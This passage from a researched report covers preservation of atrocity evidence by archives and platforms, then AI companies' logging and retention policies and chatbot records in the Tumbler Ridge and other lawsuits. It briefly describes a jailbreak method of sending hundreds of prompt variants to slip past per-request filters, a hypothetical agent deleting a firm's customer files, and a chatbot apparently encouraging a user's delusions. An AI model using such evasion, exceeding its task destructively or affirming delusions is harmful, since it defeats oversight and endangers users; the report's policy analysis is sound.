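McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 current and former ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Most did not think deepfakes (convincing AI-made recordings) would fundamentally change how they treat evidence. They expected lawyers not to knowingly submit fake material, and to challenge anything suspicious from the other side. The judges disagreed about who should have to prove whether a video is real, and when. One thought the party relying on a video must always prove it is real, while another thought it wasteful to demand technical proof for videos that nobody disputes.

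This confidence may be partly out of date. Three of the 12 judges had not come across the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of those learned it from the paperwork for their interview. When one judge seemed worried, the interviewers offered reassurance that a very convincing fake of the kind of video used in atrocity trials would be rather difficult to make. Video generators have improved since then. The judges' approach also relies on the defence having the money and expertise to spot a good fake, and one judge worried that defence teams might lack the resources even to go through all the videos.

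Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024) argued that open-source verification still offers a way to resolve such doubts. Whether it does depends on how many fakes the checks catch. Suppose that 20% of the videos from a war are fake, and that a location check passes every genuine video but only 10% of the fakes. About 2.4% of the videos that pass would be fake. A second check that is equally good and fully independent would reduce this to about 0.25%. But if the forger built the scene from the same satellite images that the investigators use, the location check may catch almost nothing. Footage of the same event from several unconnected people is much harder to fake, and so is testimony from someone who was there.

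Archives can also help show that old footage wasn't generated by AI. If an outside party recorded a video's hash in 2013, nobody could have made the video with a generator from 2026. One judge made a similar point about phone videos from Timbuktu, which date from before the technology existed. An early date doesn't rule out staging or older editing methods, and this check cannot help with footage from new wars.

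### Lost metadata and closed platforms

Platforms often remove a phone's metadata from uploaded videos, so the archive's copy lacks it. The Protocol recommends verifying the video in other ways, such as by checking landmarks and shadows. This method works for a street but much less well for a bare cell or a stretch of desert.

Another approach is to record the data securely from the start. EyeWitness to Atrocities, the organisation Bienfait works for, has an app that embeds the date, time and location in the footage and sends it to a secure server. McDermott and colleagues expected most people to keep using their ordinary camera and messaging apps for many years. Phones with similar protection built in are likely to cost more than many people in war zones can afford.

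Archives also depend on access to the platforms. Many used data interfaces that let software copy public posts in bulk. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its interface in 2023. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Only approved researchers can use its replacement. An archive that cannot afford or obtain access may learn of a post only after the platform has removed it.

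EU law requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only to study risks to society within the EU, so saving evidence of a bombing in Sudan may not qualify. Archives can still copy pages by hand or scrape them without permission. Scraping against a site's terms of service is not in itself illegal, according to the Protocol, but the site may ban the archive. Breaking those terms should not normally make the evidence inadmissible at the ICC, because the court's exclusion rule covers violations of the ICC's statute and of human rights.

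### Money, staff and attacks

Verification is slow. At ten minutes per item, checking the more than seven million records in Mnemonic's Syrian collection would take about 1.2 million hours, or roughly 650 years of full-time work for one person. Jamila Ghaddar, an archivist working on Gaza, told SBS that it might take dozens or even hundreds of organisations to begin capturing most of the material from that war.

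Archives can save material automatically and verify only what a case needs. The hash and log from the day of capture let an analyst start work ten years later and confirm that the file has not changed. But someone has to pay for storage in the meantime, and an archive that runs out of money may have to delete its copies, as a platform does when its retention period ends.

People still have to watch the material, and repeated exposure to it can cause secondary trauma. The Protocol recommends turning off the sound when it isn't needed, shrinking the picture, covering graphic parts of the frame, warning colleagues before sharing a file, and not working alone or late at night. Mnemonic's staff use some of the same methods and focus on a street sign or a timestamp when that is enough. These precautions reduce exposure but can't eliminate it, because an analyst who needs to identify a dialect or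 a weapon from its sound has to listen.

Attackers also target archives. In October 2024, hackers stole data on about 31 million user accounts from the Internet Archive and forced it offline for several days. Keeping copies in different places protects the record against attacks, fire and disk failure, and archives can check hashes to see whether an intruder has altered anything. Data theft is harder to put right, because a witness's name cannot be made secret again once it leaks. Archives can limit the damage by storing names separately from the footage, encrypting them and giving few people access.

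Political pressure can cut archives and courts off from tools they need. McDermott and colleagues noted that after the United States sanctioned several ICC judges and prosecution staff, the threat of further sanctions led the court to replace Microsoft's office software with a European open-source alternative. An archive that keeps all its copies with American cloud companies would face the same risk, even if those copies were on three continents.

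## Evidence lockers and what companies have done about them

Archives such as Mnemonic's can save only what their staff and software find before it disappears, and they don't receive platforms' account data. An evidence locker would take removed material directly from the platform. The 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article that Al Majalla reprinted described lockers run either by outside nonprofits or by the companies themselves. Nobody appears to have built a locker for atrocity evidence from all the large platforms. Meta has adopted its own approach to keeping such material longer but has published almost nothing about how it works.

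### The choices in designing a locker

The platform that removed the clip of the market airstrike is the obvious depositor, because it holds the uploaded file and the metadata, but it gains little from depositing them. A law could require it to do so, as US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. Without such a law, the locker depends on companies' goodwill. The *Foreign Affairs* article argued that companies still have reasons to cooperate. Under UN principles, they have a responsibility to prevent or reduce human rights abuses linked to their operations, and advertisers, legislators and employees can embarrass them. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its employees protested. But such pressure tends to rise and fall with news coverage, and a locker has to last for decades.

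The next choice is what to put in the locker. "War crime" is a legal conclusion, and a classifier can't reliably draw it from a video. The article suggested using definitions from UN bodies, or starting with clear cases such as mass killings and chemical attacks. A locker limited to clear cases would have kept footage of the al-Werfalli executions but missed most of the Myanmar army's network of pages, which Facebook removed for misrepresenting who ran them.

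A locker also needs a retention period. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar recommended that platforms keep removed material about the crimes there indefinitely, for use by courts and other credible bodies. Under the simple model of delays used earlier, if requests arrive an average of 15 years after removal, a locker would have to keep an item for about 35 years to have a 90% chance of still holding it when someone asks.

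The hardest choice is who gets access. Prosecutors, defence lawyers, UN investigators, journalists and historians all have some claim to the material, and each could misuse it. It is also hard to request a clip that a filter blocked before anyone saw it. An investigator could ask for everything the platform removed from one town on one day, but she would also receive a lot of material about people unconnected to the strike she is investigating.

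*Digital Lockers*, a report by the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, compares five models of archive. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, existing archives for other kinds of crime differ in who submits and holds the material, whether the law compels companies to preserve it, and who may see it. The table compares four existing or partly built arrangements on these points.

| Arrangement | Example | Strength | Weakness |
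|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps removed material itself | Facebook's copies of the Myanmar pages | Has the account data and the shortest chain of custody | The company decides what to keep, and can change its mind |
| The law makes companies report to a named custodian | The US system for child sexual abuse material | Doesn't depend on goodwill or on an investigator asking first | Needs legislation and a clear definition of what qualifies |
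| An outside body collects public posts | Mnemonic's archives | Independent of companies and governments | Misses what filters block, and lacks account data |
| Police forces share a database | Europol's planned database on international crimes | Investigators can exchange evidence across borders | Designed for police, so it may exclude charities and journalists |

Tech Against Terrorism, a project launched with UN backing, planned another collection outside the technology companies. Its director, Adam Hadley, told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that the platform would hold verified terrorist material from open sources and existing datasets. It would also alert small platforms to terrorist content on their services, which would help them remove it. Technology companies, researchers and civil society groups would have access to the collection, but to protect privacy, nobody would be able to trace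 the users who had posted the material. That would be a problem in criminal cases, where prosecutors often need to know who posted a video.

### Three proposals for atrocity evidence

Human Rights Watch proposed an independent body that would work like a research library with restricted access. Platforms would send it the public posts they had removed as terrorist or violent extremist, along with other removed material that could be evidence of serious crimes. It would also receive content from accounts that companies had closed for hiding who ran them, including the Myanmar pages. The body would need legal authority to hold this material but would have no statutory tie to any government.

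Unlike the US centre for child abuse material, the library would not automatically notify the police. This would protect witnesses whose own government committed the crime. It would also limit the damage from mistakes, since a harmless video added in error would take up storage but not trigger a police report. A child protection worker told Human Rights Watch that the US centre had sometimes listed material that didn't meet the legal definition and had wrongly notified law enforcement.

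Applicants would need accreditation, and the library would decide separately on access to a post and access to the data about its author. Human Rights Watch left much of the rest to a consultation, including how the library could lawfully share a video with a researcher in a country where watching it is a crime, and how people affected by a decision could appeal.

White proposed a single standing investigative body, ready when the next conflict starts, with a locker as a central part of it. The UN has set up separate bodies for Syria, Iraq and Myanmar, and each had to find money, staff and computer systems before it could begin. The standing body would also negotiate one set of agreements with the platforms, covering who could request material and what kinds the platforms would share. This would be easier for a company than dealing with dozens of investigators who each have their own procedures.

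White's design also helps the accused more than most designs do. Defence teams at international courts usually have far less money than prosecutors. If both sides could search the same store, a defence lawyer could look for a second video that shows an accused commander somewhere else. But the standing body would have no more power over companies than today's investigators. White acknowledged that creating it would take significant political will, and that it would probably rely on voluntary contributions.

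Alexa Koenig of the Berkeley centre made the most modest proposal. In an interview with Thompson in *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*, she suggested that companies choose a place and a period and keep the graphic material they remove from it for longer. For example, a company could do this for all material from Sudan since the war began there in April 2023 that its systems remove as graphic. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular video shows a war crime. The systems already find graphic content, so the only new step would be to store it separately.

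A simple rule can miss important evidence. A refugee in Germany may upload a video filmed in Darfur, and a rule based on the uploader's location would miss it. A rule that starts on the day a company notices the war would miss earlier evidence if the killings began a month before. A rule that covers only graphic material would leave out a commander's speech to his troops, which may be the best evidence of what he intended. A company could widen the rule to everything it removes from the area, for any reason, but it would then have to store a great deal of spam.

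Koenig's rule doesn't settle who should hold the material. Some ICC judges told her team that they would like to receive it directly from the company, with the metadata intact and a clear chain of custody from uploader to company to court. An intermediary adds a link to that chain, but it might know better how to handle such material lawfully, and a platform might be glad to give it up. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, which describes a joint project with the International Bar Association and the Berkeley centre, takes the firmest position, that technology companies should not be the custodians of evidence of international crimes and do not want to be. The project began in March 2022 to study whether an international investigative body could gain the power to compel companies directly.

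### Pressure on the companies

For years the requests came mainly from human rights groups. When Human Rights Watch asked in 2020 whether companies had any process for giving journalists or charities access to removed content, Facebook and Google did not answer the question. Twitter said it supported work on the problem by a legal working group at GIFCT, the companies' counterterrorism forum.

In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, four members of the US Congress wrote to the heads of YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Meta on 12 May 2022, asking them to create a digital archive of war crimes evidence, Thompson reported. The request had no legal force. Koenig told Thompson at the time that YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had been discussing the idea for a long time and that TikTok was just beginning. She thought Telegram had been "very hands off", which matters because so much footage from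 Ukraine appears there.

A more formal demand came from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023) concerns a Facebook video posted in October 2022. The video shows soldiers, apparently from Azerbaijan, pulling wounded Armenian soldiers out of rubble while someone shouts abuse at one of them. Someone had covered the captors' faces with black squares but left the prisoners' faces visible.

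Meta's rules forbid posts that identify prisoners of war, in line with the Geneva Convention's ban on exposing prisoners to public curiosity. The company still left the video up behind a warning screen, because it might be evidence of war crimes and organisations were using such videos to press Azerbaijan to stop the abuse. The Board agreed with that decision on 13 June 2023.

The Board then looked beyond the single post and told Meta to commit to preserving evidence of atrocities and, where appropriate, sharing it with competent authorities. This built on a recommendation from the Board's 2021 decision about Donald Trump's suspension. Meta was to write a protocol setting out when preservation starts and ends, how long it lasts, who may ask for it, and how courts and international investigators could obtain the material. The Board separately recommended that Meta publish the protocol.

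The Board wanted preservation to cover posts that stay up as well as those Meta removes. This is sensible, since a user can take down a post at any time or lose their account. Several groups that commented on the case had asked for more clarity about Meta's practices. TRIAL International represents victims before national and international bodies, and its *Public Comment Submission* (2023) stressed the importance of preserving content that may depict international crimes.

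### Meta's answer

Meta replied on 11 August 2023 that it would implement the main recommendation "in part". In its *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), the company committed to a consistent approach to retaining potential evidence of atrocities that would take account of specific requests from international courts and investigators. It said the approach was nearly finished and would let it keep such content longer than usual.

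Meta was more guarded about sharing. It cited legal, regulatory and privacy difficulties with any new route for disclosure and promised only to keep talking to experts. It also argued that the retention periods it already has for appeals may in many cases give investigators enough time. That is doubtful for war crimes, where the first request often comes years later. As for publication, Meta offered the Board a confidential briefing and said it would look for ways to tell the public more.

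The Board raised the subject again that December in its first expedited decisions, which concerned two videos from the Israel-Hamas war. One, which Meta's automated systems had removed from Instagram, showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. According to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, the Board urged Meta to preserve removed posts that may contain evidence of human rights violations.

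In August 2024 Meta announced that it had completed "a new approach to retaining potential evidence of war crimes". *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2024) listed this among the half-year's achievements, but the summary gave no details. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) summarised progress on the 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but did not include evidence retention among the highlights.

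Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated on 7 August 2026, marks both evidence recommendations as "Implementing in Part" and "Complete". Under Meta's definition, a "complete" recommendation may be only partly implemented, and the company will give no further updates on it. But the Board had said it would consider the second recommendation implemented when Meta publicly shared the protocol, which Meta does not appear to have done.

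The public knows that Meta has an approach to preservation, that it allows longer retention, and that requests from international bodies have some influence. Meta has not disclosed which conflicts the approach covers, what triggers preservation, how long the longer retention period lasts, or how many items the company holds. The Board may know more from its confidential briefing.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If armed groups knew exactly what triggers preservation, they could try to avoid it, and a list of the conflicts covered would draw complaints from the governments involved. But perpetrators would learn little from the retention period, and investigators need to know it more than anything else. Without it, a prosecutor who opens a case in 2027 about a 2023 massacre can't tell whether a request to Meta is worth the months it will take. The secrecy also means that no one outside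 the company can check whether the approach works.

Koenig, who had welcomed the recommendation in Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability*, hoped Meta's protocol would become a model for other companies, though they can't easily copy a protocol they haven't seen. Koenig expected an international locker to be years away because questions about security, governance and access were unanswered, and saw direct sharing by companies as an important step in the meantime.

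YouTube seems to have made no public commitment like Meta's. It has confirmed that it preserves content after removal, and it once restored a video after two years, but neither fact commits it to keeping evidence. Improve the News' *War Crimes Evidence Being Erased on Social Media Platforms by AI* summarised the view of the companies' defenders as "platforms are not archives", with preservation left to human rights groups. That fairly describes what the companies were built for, but human rights groups cannot save what filters block at upload. Platforms that do not archive this material themselves would at least have to hand it to an organisation that does.

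### Twitter's archive of influence operations

Twitter did run a public archive of material it had removed, though for a different purpose. In October 2018 it released the posts of accounts it had closed as state-backed influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). The first release covered 3,841 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and 770 that appeared to come from Iran, with more than ten million tweets between them. Over the next three years Twitter added sets from China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere.

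Anyone could download the data. Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts with few followers, in case it had included a real person by mistake, but researchers could apply for the unmasked version. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute were among those that published studies of it. They could examine when the accounts posted, which accounts repeated each other and what they had talked about before turning to politics. Outsiders could not have gathered this from the site once Twitter had closed the accounts.

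In December 2021 Twitter said it would move to sharing such data with a vetted group of researchers. That programme stalled after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff. No law required the archive, so the company could let it lapse.

The archive shows that a platform can remove material and still let outsiders study it, but it was an easier case than atrocity footage. Most of the authors were paid or fake, so they had weak claims to privacy, and the posts were mostly text and pictures that would do little harm if people saw them again. Letting the public download execution videos would repeat the harm that led to their removal.

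*Platform Accountability Through Digital Poison Cabinets* proposes a more restricted version. The name comes from the *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet, in which German libraries locked up dangerous books instead of burning them. In the sixteenth century a duke of Bavaria kept hundreds of heretical books this way so that his court could study its enemies' arguments. A platform would likewise put removed posts in a secure archive, with a note of what it did and why. Archivists would redact the posts, and accredited researchers could see them after months or years.

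The delay makes sense for content that becomes less harmful over time. Posts spreading false claims about Covid-19 were dangerous in 2020, but they are much less so once most people have been vaccinated, and they remain useful to anyone studying how platforms handled the pandemic. A delay works less well for atrocity footage. Showing a witness's face can endanger her for as long as the regime she filmed stays in power, and a family's grief has no fixed end. Redaction also removes details that a court needs. Koenig told Thompson that, for reasons like these, the field had moved away from one big dataset open to everyone. She now saw a need for a public archive for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence, and another for social scientists who study platforms and propaganda.

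### Objections to keeping the material

The people in the footage rarely agreed to be in it. The Armenian prisoners could not refuse, and the person filming may have meant to humiliate them. A locker keeps the humiliating footage, perhaps for decades, and lets strangers watch it. Prisoners often have the strongest interest in a trial, and a video can prove to their families that they were alive when they were captured, but we can only guess what a particular victim wants. A locker could do better by letting people who appear in a video, or their relatives, ask for limits on its use.

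Guatemala faced the same question with paper records. In 2005 its government decided to make public the archive of the former National Police, nearly five miles of documents with names and photographs of people the police had arrested. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, told Human Rights Watch that privacy in such archives matters but is not absolute, because a society has a right "to know its own terrible history". Her argument supports keeping the files more strongly than publishing them, because historians can wait to see a file until any witness it might endanger has died.

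Hostile governments are a greater danger than historians. A state that bombed the market would want to know who filmed it, and it could pose as an investigator, bribe an employee or go to court. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted the locker to be audited regularly and based in a country where it could operate without government interference. No country can guarantee that, as the US sanctions on ICC judges showed. But governments already influence what platforms remove. Practitioners told White that videos showing military vehicles but no violence had disappeared, while violent videos without such links to a state stayed up. They suspected official pressure. A locker would make such pressure less effective because it would preserve the removed videos.

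Leaks are another risk. A company that deletes everything after 90 days has little to leak, while a locker gathers the most sensitive files from many conflicts in one place and keeps them for decades. If the chance of a serious breach is 2% a year, the chance over 15 years is about 26%. A locker can reduce this risk by encrypting its files so that two separate organisations must cooperate to read them. If an intruder had to break into both in the same year, and the breaches were independent, the risk over 15 years would fall to about 0.6%. Real breaches are seldom independent, because organisations use the same software and the same employee can deceive both.

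Copyright seems the easiest problem to solve. The person who filmed a video usually owns the rights to it, and Koenig asked whether storing or sharing the video would infringe them. A store that nobody can use for entertainment does little damage to the market for a film, and legislators could write an exception, as they have for libraries. Copyright can also help keep harmful material out of circulation. After the Second World War, the Allies transferred the rights in Hitler's writings to Bavaria, which used them to forbid reprints until the copyright expired at the end of 2015.

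Storage is only part of the cost of an evidence locker. In the quarter described earlier, YouTube removed about 1.17 million videos as violent, graphic or promoting extremism. If each takes up 100 megabytes, a year of removals at that rate comes to about 470 terabytes, and ten years to 4,700. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing three copies of the ten-year collection would cost around $3.4 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but it is a serious sum for a charity. A locker also has to pay lawyers to assess requests, engineers to keep intruders out, and people who know the languages, and it has to look after staff who watch the material. Koenig suggested that social media companies and large governments contribute at the start to a permanent endowment. That would protect the locker if a single donor withdrew support, as long as donors couldn't attach conditions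 to the endowment.

The hardest objection to answer is that lockers may preserve evidence from some wars and not others. Critics have long faulted the ICC for focusing almost exclusively on crimes committed in Africa. The *Foreign Affairs* article warned that lockers could likewise reflect the interests of their Western backers, and called for preservation regardless of politics or geography. Koenig's rule cannot fully meet that demand, because someone has to choose which places and periods it covers.

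Meta found the Armenian video only because its security team was following the conflict and saw the same footage on Twitter. The page that posted it had fewer than 1,000 followers, fewer than 100 people had watched it, and no user had reported it. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not used its crisis protocol, which gives reviewers extra powers in an emergency, for the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia. An evidence locker limited to conflicts that a company had formally declared crises would not have preserved the video.

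An outside trigger, such as the opening of a UN inquiry or a set number of recorded deaths, would be fairer. However, powerful states can block inquiries, and nobody counts the dead reliably in the worst-reported wars. Working with trusted local groups in each country, as Koenig suggests, would help with the places that outsiders overlook. But trust would again be a problem in a civil war, where each side tends to regard the other's human rights groups as partisan.

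## What AI companies record and when they delete it

After a platform removes an atrocity video, a copy may survive on a witness's phone or in an archive such as Mnemonic's. No outside archive can copy a private conversation with a chatbot. Unless the user saves it, the only record is on the servers of the AI company or of a business whose product uses the company's model. What investigators can learn later depends on which records these companies make and when they delete them.

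### Kinds of record

AI agents use other software to carry out tasks, for example by browsing websites or editing files. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to tidy its cloud storage, and the agent deletes the firm's customer files. The table lists the records this could leave and the question each might help answer.

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Did the firm ask for anything that could reasonably mean deleting those files? |
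| Outputs | Did the agent warn the firm or ask for confirmation? |
| Safety-classifier scores | Did the AI company's filters notice anything wrong at the time? |
| Agent actions | Which files did the agent delete, in what order, and with whose permissions? |
| Reasoning text | What did the model write while working out what to do? |
| Account decisions | Had the AI company seen similar trouble on this account, and what did its staff do? |
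| Model version and settings | Can anyone run the same system again to see whether it repeats the mistake? |

AI companies differ in how much they log. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which lets other businesses' software use its models. According to OpenAI's documentation, these logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, also lists "model thinking steps" and screen captures among the data Google collects. Thinking steps need care as evidence, because they can leave out things that influenced the model's answer.

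Logs of actions are more reliable, but they are often scattered. When an agent sends data to an outside service, that service's own retention rules apply, so an investigator may have to ask several companies about a single task.

Some of these records last only days. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud keeps session data from its Deep Research agent for seven days. CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes flaws in software, deletes the customer's source code within seconds of finishing and the rest of the session record after seven days. Customers can turn on fuller logging of requests and responses for a model, but it is off by default. If a firm notices damage two weeks later, turning on logging then won't recover the earlier requests and responses.

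### How long companies keep chats

The next table shows the main rules at three companies in early December 2026. The rules come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*; Google's privacy notice and *Abuse monitoring*; and the companies' documentation for business customers.

| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
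|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Business use of the API, by default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini API |
| Business use with zero retention | No prompts or outputs, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No prompts or outputs, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse; classifier results stay | Only if the customer changes several settings, and not for every feature |
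| Flagged material | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Chats up to two years, classifier scores up to seven | Prompts up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

A smaller provider can set a stricter limit on how long it keeps ordinary chats. The University of Mainz in Germany runs its own AI chat service, which stores every chat for 30 days unless the user archives it, according to the university's *AI Chat* help page.

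A video platform may remove a war video that its classifier flags, but an AI company can keep a flagged chat for longer. Anthropic, for example, can keep one for two years, even if the user deletes it the same day. The record most at risk at an AI company is therefore a harmful conversation that the classifier missed and the user deleted.

Two years is still short for serious investigations. In the simple model used earlier, with an average delay of three years before anyone asks, a 30-day retention period keeps less than 3% of the items that someone eventually requests. Two years keeps about 49%, and seven years about 90%. Anthropic would then often hold the score long after deleting the chat it was based on. An investigator could learn that a classifier had rated a conversation as dangerous but couldn't check whether the rating was right.

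Google's three-year rule has a different weakness, because Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the user, but the text may survive without anyone being able to find it by the user's name or prove who wrote it.

The exemptions for business customers favour large organisations. According to Google's cloud documentation, the 90-day logging of flagged prompts applies to customers on the standard online terms but not to those with a negotiated master agreement. A bank or ministry that uses AI in decisions about thousands of people may therefore leave less of a record with the provider than a student does. It may keep its own logs, but then the organisation accountable for the decisions also controls the evidence.

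Retention periods change over time and differ between products, so investigators need to know which policy applied on the day of an incident. Anthropic kept user feedback for ten years under an older version of its policy and keeps it for five under the current one. OpenAI could keep deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, an early agent, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT conversations, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*.

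### The dispute over zero retention

Until 2026, AI companies commonly offered large customers contracts under which the AI company kept no prompts or outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering such contracts for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record would treat them as separate failures or near misses and not detect the campaign. Stolen passwords and long espionage operations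 raise the same problem.

Anthropic expected to lose business over the change. It wrote in a risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Many customers had good reasons to object. Law firms hold privileged documents, drug companies hold safety reports, and banks must account for every outside firm that stores their data.

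OpenAI sided with the customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026. It accepted that some risks appear only across several interactions, but proposed to look for them without holding content it could read. Under this proposal, either the customer stores the prompts and responses, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

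Two weeks later Anthropic moved in the same direction, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts and their own staff review the alerts. The 30-day rule remains the default, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready.

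Both designs keep a record where a strict zero-retention contract would keep none, but they leave it with the customer. That works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's password, because the customer wants the culprit found. But a customer who is misusing the model could delete everything that explained an alert, and OpenAI would know only that its systems had raised one of a certain severity.

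### Why deletion protects people

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble, their marriages and their politics, often in more detail than they would put in an email. The longer a company keeps these conversations, the more a thief or a government can obtain at once. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 150 on file if the company deletes them after 30 days, about 2,700 if it deletes them after 18 months, and more than 9,000 after five years if it never deletes them.

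In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Governments can also demand whatever a company holds, so a dissident who asked a chatbot how to leave the country is safer if the company has deleted the question.

Users also rely on deletion. In 2025 many were alarmed to learn that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats they had deleted. VentureBeat reported that one post asking whether deleted chats were "being saved to be investigated by a judge" drew more than a million views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling for an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer or doctor. Such a privilege would protect users, but it could also protect the company from people its product had harmed, depending on who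 could invoke it.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased when the company no longer needs it, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when they object and the company has no overriding reason to keep using it. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data for legal duties, legal claims, archiving, research, public health or freedom of expression.

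Google's legal basis for using Gemini chats to improve its services or prevent abuse is its "legitimate interests", not consent, so a user who wants Google to stop has to object, and Google can weigh the objection against its own reasons. California gives residents a right to deletion, as Terms.Law notes, but deletion doesn't remove data from a model already trained on it.

A less familiar right in European law can also help injured users. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. The company may do little with the data except store it, so the user keeps the evidence without wider exposure. But the user has to know about the right and ask before the retention period ends.

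### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 while scanning for misuse, including use that might further violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

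OpenAI said it refers users to the police only when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to the British Columbia government, the company met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the earlier chats. The officials did not know about the account, so they could not have asked about it. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

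After the ban, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. Since the shooting, OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

At least some of the chats from before the ban survived. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a lawsuit quotes one from spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts. Under OpenAI's current rules, this could be because users' saved chats have no expiry date or because the company can keep material longer for security reasons. OpenAI does not seem to have said which applied.

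Under today's policies, the chat could have been erased before the shooting if other choices had been made. Suppose the chat took place on 1 May 2025. If she had deleted it the next day and no classifier had flagged it, OpenAI would have erased it by June. The Mainz service would also have erased it by June unless she had archived it. A business that ran its own chatbot through OpenAI's API might have kept a copy, but OpenAI's default log would have expired eight months before the shooting. Under Google's default setting, the chat would still have existed in February 2026.

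Many people wanted the records. Families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI in April, and another thirty people who were present at the shooting filed complaints on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The provincial government is also suing, and Canada's federal police are investigating the shooting. But the public first read parts of the conversations that September in the American magazine *Mother Jones*. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) reported that the magazine did not disclose its sources. The magazine's reporter was still trying to get answers from OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

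OpenAI fought to keep the logs in the lawsuits sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. On 3 December the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley said that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She allowed the parties to withhold only narrow passages, including advice on making explosives and other weapons.

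OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, the US law that kept The Gambia from obtaining the private messages of Myanmar's officials. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling was about sealing documents already in a lawsuit, and OpenAI could argue the point better in another case. But if other courts agree, people suing over an AI system's conduct will be able to get private records more easily than The Gambia could. Chatbot users would also lose a protection that people have when they write to each other.

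### Access to chats after a death

Other lawsuits show that access to a user's chats can depend on who holds the user's device. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted them when they sued OpenAI that August. They did not need OpenAI's permission to read them. If he had deleted the chats or used the temporary mode, his parents would have had to ask OpenAI for records, probably without knowing what to ask for.

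In a Connecticut case, the victim's family had no such access. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December and said the company had declined to provide the full history. Adams had not taken part in the chats, so her estate had only the parts Soelberg had posted.

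### Banned accounts

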